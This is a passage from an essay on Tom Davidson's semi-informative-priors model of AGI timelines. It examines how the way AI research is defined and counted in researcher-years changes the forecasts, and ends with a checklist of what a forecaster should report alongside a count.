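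If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the same formula with 11% growth gives a 5% chance of AGI over the following ten years, before any adjustment for what current AI systems can do.

The forecast also depends on the choice of 4.3%. Davidson points out that a national average gives large fields more weight, so 4.3% could be the average of a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8%. When he doubles the typical rate to 8.6%, his central forecast falls from 8% to 5%.

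### Where the growth rates come from

None of the sources Davidson reviewed directly reports how fast the number of AI researchers has grown. He uses papers, conference attendance and headcounts instead, and each implies a different boundary for what counts as AI research. The last column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each growth rate.

| Measure | Growth per year | Who or what it includes | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
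|---|---|---|---|
| OECD count of AI publications, last ten years to 2019 | 3% | Publications labelled as AI | 3.2% |
| The same count, 1980 to 2019 | 9% | Publications labelled as AI | 7.1% |
| Peer-reviewed papers in the 2019 AI Index, last 20 years | 11.4% | Labelled papers that passed review, so no secret company research | 8.1% |
| 22,400 conference authors, up from an assumed 10 researchers in 1956 | 13% | People who published at a few leading conferences | 8.7% |
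| 200,000 researchers in Tencent's study, up from the same 10 | 17% | People working in the technology industry | 10% |
| Attendance at the largest conferences, 2011 to 2018 | 21% | Anyone who attended, whether or not they did research | 11% |

Davidson also cites an unpublished article in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the growth in researchers between 3% and 12%.

The measures in the table rely mainly on labels and job descriptions, and none applies the aim test or the contribution test. A forecaster who counts failed attempts at AGI and then uses 11% for future growth is using two different boundaries for AI research. That may be acceptable if the share of researchers pursuing AGI is stable, but it has probably risen since several large companies adopted AGI as a goal.

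The extremes of the range are also implausible as average growth rates since 1956. Starting from ten researchers, growth of 3% a year would have produced only 66 by 2020, while growth of 21% would have produced 2 million. The 3% comes from one recent decade of publications and the 21% from a boom in attendance. The formula applies these rates to the whole history of the field, though either might be a reasonable guess for the next few years.

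The two headcounts are inconsistent because they start from 10, roughly the number of people at Dartmouth, but their final figures include people with a much looser connection to AI. Starting with 50 researchers, to allow for colleagues elsewhere, lowers the growth in conference authors from 13% to about 10% a year and the forecast from 8.7% to 7.6%.

### Three invented tallies

Totals show the effect of the boundary more clearly than growth rates, which hide the early stock. Suppose three forecasters count AI research from 1956 to the end of 2026. The figures in this example are invented.

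Tally A is a narrow count that grows from 100 to 400,000 researcher-years. Tally B is 50 times as large throughout, which would happen if the forecaster also counted 49 supporting staff for every researcher. Tally C ends at 20 million, like B, but starts at 200,000 because it includes large fields that existed long before Dartmouth.

For percentage trials, the table uses 1,265 virtual failures, which is Davidson's 299 typical years multiplied by the 4.23 trials in a year of 4.3% growth. For absolute trials, it uses an arbitrary 100 million. Each tally keeps growing at its own past average rate for the next ten years.

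| | Tally A | Tally B | Tally C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stock in 1956 | 100 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Total by the end of 2026 | 400,000 | 20 million | 20 million |
| Average growth per year | 12.6% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Percentage trials so far | 834 | 834 | 463 |
| Percentage trials in the next ten years | 119 | 119 | 66 |
| Chance of AGI in ten years, percentage trials | 5.4% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Chance of AGI in ten years, absolute trials | 0.9% | 27% | 13% |

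With percentage trials, A and B give the same forecast, because both totals are 4,000 times their early stock and the factor of 50 cancels. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know whether a typical researcher had one assistant or five, as long as the number stayed about the same.

C has the same total as B but a much larger early stock. Each doubling of the early stock removes about 70 trials, so going from 5,000 to 200,000, which is more than five doublings, removes 371. Having fewer past failures raises the chance of success, but C has also grown more slowly, so the next ten years contain fewer trials. In this example the slower growth has the larger effect, so C's forecast is lower than B's.

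The result depends on assuming that past growth continues. If all three tallies instead grew by 11% a year, each would add 105 trials over the next ten years. A and B would then both give a forecast of 4.8%, while C, the broad count with the large early stock, would give 5.7%. Someone who includes older fields should estimate their future growth separately, because it can determine whether including them raises or lowers the forecast.

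Growth in the number of AI researchers may also stop. Davidson notes that it can't continue at 11% a year indefinitely, because researchers would eventually make up most of the world's population. Suppose a field has accumulated 1.7 million researcher-years and adds a constant 170,000 a year. It produces about 10 percentage trials in the next year, but only 5 a year ten years later. Over the whole decade it produces 70, compared with 105 if cumulative effort keeps growing by 11% a year. With absolute trials, a constant workforce produces the same number every year.

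### Setting virtual failures on the same boundary

With absolute trials, AGI appears about 30 times as likely under B as under A. This is because the two forecasters have used the same number of virtual failures for different units, not because they have discovered different facts.

With 100 million virtual failures, a forecaster expects an even chance of success after 100 million researcher-years. Under A, all of those are years of narrowly defined AI research, but under B only one in 50 is, which makes 2 million. A forecaster who uses B with the same number of virtual failures has therefore assumed, probably without meaning to, that AGI is 50 times easier to reach. Giving A 2 million virtual failures raises its forecast from 0.9% to 27%, the same as B's.

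One way to avoid this mistake is to start with a judgement about calendar time and convert it into researcher-years. Suppose, as in Davidson's central estimate, that someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 25% chance within a century. With one virtual success, F must then be three times the research done in that century. If each tally keeps growing at its average rate until 2056, F is 42 million for A, 2.1 billion for B and 431 million for C. The chances of AGI in the next ten years become 2.1%, 2.1% and 4.0%. The conversion removes the difference between A and B, and most of the difference between them and C.

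The drawback of the conversion is that the forecaster has to project the field's growth for another 30 years. As an alternative for future research, Davidson suggests finding out how much research other ambitious projects needed. The boundary of what counts as research would then have to be the same for those projects as for AI. If a count for spaceflight included only people who worked on rockets, a forecaster could not compare it with a count for AI that included chip designers and statisticians.

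With percentage trials, the boundary affects F through the typical growth rate. A broad count of AI research should be compared with equally broad counts of other fields, which would probably grow more slowly than narrow ones. If a typical field counted as broadly as C grew by 3% a year, 299 typical years would contain 888 trials instead of 1,265. C's forecast would rise from 3.7% to 4.7%, closer to A's 5.4%.

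Uncertainty about the typical growth rate can affect the forecast as much as the choice of boundary. Doubling the rate to 8.6% makes F 2,479 and lowers A's forecast to 3.5%, a slightly larger drop than replacing A with C causes.

A forecaster also has to set F without using the failures since the start date. In an online discussion of his framework, Davidson accepted that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, which would mean the range was too low.

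### A real range: niplav's estimates

Uncertainty about a single boundary can produce a wide range of totals, as niplav's (2025) estimates show. The first version of the model ranged from 380,000 to 6.3 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.5 million. niplav then added separate growth rates for the two AI winters and reduced the uncertainty for the early and most recent years. This added historical detail widened the range from 17-fold to the 36-fold range given earlier.

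The model has no early stock of researcher-years, so the table adds 1,000, as in earlier examples. The table uses the same numbers of virtual failures as before and again extends the average growth since 1956 for ten years.

| Estimate | Total | Percentage trials so far | Chance in ten years, percentage trials | Chance in ten years, absolute trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, low | 380,000 | 597 | 4.4% | 0.5% |
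| First version, mean | 1.5 million | 735 | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| First version, high | 6.3 million | 879 | 5.5% | 13% |
| Revised, low | 150,000 | 504 | 3.9% | 0.16% |
| Revised, mean | 1.7 million | 748 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Revised, high | 5.4 million | 864 | 5.5% | 11% |

The revised range changes the forecast by less than two percentage points with percentage trials, but with absolute trials the highest forecast is 70 times the lowest.

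Whether the 70-fold difference is real depends on where F came from. The low and high totals are estimates of how many people did the same kind of work, so they use the same unit. If F is based on the researcher-years that other projects needed, it should stay the same, and the forecaster really is that uncertain. But if F is based on a 25% chance within a century, it has to change with the total. The revised range then gives forecasts between 2.0% and 3.8%, with the highest coming from the smallest total, because a field that has grown slowly has already done a larger share of its first century's research.

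The revised code also mistakenly leaves the second AI winter out of its calculation for 1994 to 2011, so with middle values the workforce nearly doubles in 1994 and then falls by a third in 2012. Correcting this lowers the total by only about 4%, because nearly nine tenths of the research in the model dates from 2012 or later.

That concentration matters more for niplav's question. niplav wanted the estimate to show how hard people had looked for a cleverer route to intelligence than deep learning, as evidence about whether one exists. Much of the research since 2012 has been on deep learning itself, so it can't count as a failed search for an alternative. A count for that purpose should exclude most of that work, which might leave only a small fraction of the 1.7 million.

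### Combining forecasts from different boundaries

Someone who can't choose between two boundaries might average the resulting forecasts. Davidson argues that the weights should change as evidence arrives. He imagines a button that, depending on a coin toss, has either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a sound when pressed. If the first press is silent, the probability that the button has the 1% chance rises from 50% to 83%.

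The same applies to tallies A and C with percentage trials. In 1956, A would have implied a 60% chance that AGI would still be missing at the end of 2026, and C a 73% chance. Because C gave this outcome a higher probability, equal starting weights become about 45% for A and 55% for C. This lowers the combined forecast only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.4%, but the correction would be larger if one of the boundaries had made AGI seem almost certain by now.

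Changing the weights makes sense only if the boundaries represent different beliefs about what brings AGI closer. If F is properly converted, A and B are the same belief in different units, so no amount of failure is evidence for one over the other.

An academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected to reducing everything to one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a 50% chance of heads, but the second estimate deserves less confidence. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of probability estimates, each with a weight, and to choose actions that limit how much a person might regret them.

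In reply, Davidson gave an example of how this could change a decision. Suppose four of five equally weighted estimates imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away. Not investing is worth 1 in either case. The average value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average does not invest. But the most they could regret investing is 1, whereas the most they could regret not investing is 2, so someone who wants to limit regret does invest.

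Davidson used a single probability to keep the analysis simple, and said that comparing decision rules would require a model of the available actions. His example is a good reason to publish the forecasts from a narrow and a broad count separately, even alongside a preferred average. A reader who fears one outcome much more than the other may need to know how far apart the forecasts are.

### Is research a series of trials?

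A more basic objection is that research does not consist of independent attempts with the same chance of success. In an online discussion, one critic used the example of the electric light bulb. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made one, however many had tried. By the early nineteenth century people could make expensive bulbs that soon failed, and Edison's version came only after decades of improvement. The chance of success was zero for most of history and rose steeply once the materials and theory were available.

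Another reader answered that Edison found a working filament by testing thousands of materials, and that each test was much like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that those tests were only the last part of a much longer effort. Both seem right about the light bulb, so the disagreement is about how much of the history of AI resembles Edison's tests.

The objection is particularly relevant to percentage trials because many of them come early. In tally A, half of the 834 trials took place before 1991, when the field had done only 1.6% of its research to date. If that early work had no chance of producing AGI, those trials should not count as failures. Removing them raises A's forecast from 5.4% to 6.6%. The change is modest because the 1,265 virtual failures still account for most of the total.

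Davidson agrees that the model is unrealistic and discusses the point further in his reply to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. The simplest of his several responses is to start counting later. Someone who thinks AI had no chance of success in its first ten years can start in 1966, although the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping that year.

He also tries a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Suppose there are two, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100 when a trial is one calendar year. The chance of completing either one within a century is about 50%, so the chance of completing both is 25%, the same as in his usual model. By 2020 each had a 39% chance of being complete, which gives a 15% chance for both. By 2036 these figures are 45% and 20%. If AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance of its arriving by 2036 is therefore

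(20% − 15%) / (100% − 15%),

or 5.4% before rounding. His usual model gives 4.2%. With 100 achievements instead of two, and the chance within a century still fixed at 25%, the result is 6.9%.

A harder-looking task gives a higher forecast here because the chance for the whole century is fixed. The extra requirements make early success very unlikely, so more of that chance falls in later decades. If the forecaster instead thinks that the extra requirements make AGI less likely within a century, the forecast can fall. Davidson got similar results from a model in which the achievements had to come one after another. After about 50 years, its yearly chances were within a factor of two of those in his usual model.

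These results assume that we don't know how many achievements remain and that there may be only one. Davidson illustrates how much this matters with achievements that each started with a 50% chance of success in the first year and had still not succeeded after 64 years. If one remains, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If two remain, it is 4%, and if three remain, it is 0.8%. The calculation assumes that progress on one achievement is no evidence about the difficulty of the others, which Davidson considers fairly unrealistic.

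A model that includes separate achievements would also need a separate count for each. Research on image recognition might be a long series of trials for machine perception, but it would provide little evidence about the difficulty of long-term planning. Using a single total for the whole field would overstate the number of failures at any one task.

Davidson's final response relies on interpreting his mathematics as a probability distribution over total effort. He expects that another reasonable distribution, given the same views about difficulty and future growth, would change his result by less than a factor of two, though he acknowledges that his argument for this is not conclusive. I find the argument fairly convincing for percentage trials. It is less reassuring for absolute trials, where a mistake about units can change the forecast by a factor of 30.

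The model also assumes that AGI will arrive eventually if research continues to grow. When Davidson instead starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, his researcher-based forecast for 2036 falls from 7.9% to 5.7%. Failed trials raise the probability of impossibility to 28% by 2020, and a boundary that produces more failed trials raises it more. With the same starting probability, it reaches 29% by 2026 under tally A and 25% under tally C.

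Outside events can also change the chance of success. The reviewer who objected to using a single probability mentioned a government hostile to AI research, and one country attacking another that seemed about to develop AGI first. A count of past researchers doesn't account for either. Davidson accepted that his framework probably leaves out considerations nobody has thought of, and that it offers only one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

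### What to report with a count

The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, began by contrasting two kinds of mathematical paper. In an ideal one, the introduction states all the assumptions, so a reader who trusts the calculations can skip the rest. In others, readers have to search the whole paper for the key assumptions. To spare readers that search, a forecaster who uses a count of AI research should report:

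- **The purpose and boundary.** State whether the total represents failed attempts or inputs to progress, which test decides what counts, and what share of each disputed field is included in each decade.
- **The start date and early stock.** Give the early stock in researcher-years and explain where it comes from, even if it is a guess.
- **The total and the latest year's effort.** Give a range for each, and separate uncertainty about the number of people from disagreement about who belongs.
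- **The type of trial.** Say whether it is absolute or a percentage, and give the number of trials so far.
- **The virtual failures.** Give their number, the evidence for it and the boundary used in that evidence. If the evidence is a typical growth rate, give that too.
- **Future growth.** Name the source and check that it measures the same kind of work as the total.
- **Separate inputs.** Say whether computing power and the work of AI systems are included, and where.
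- **A narrow and a broad result.** Repeat the forecast with both counts, converting the virtual failures each time.
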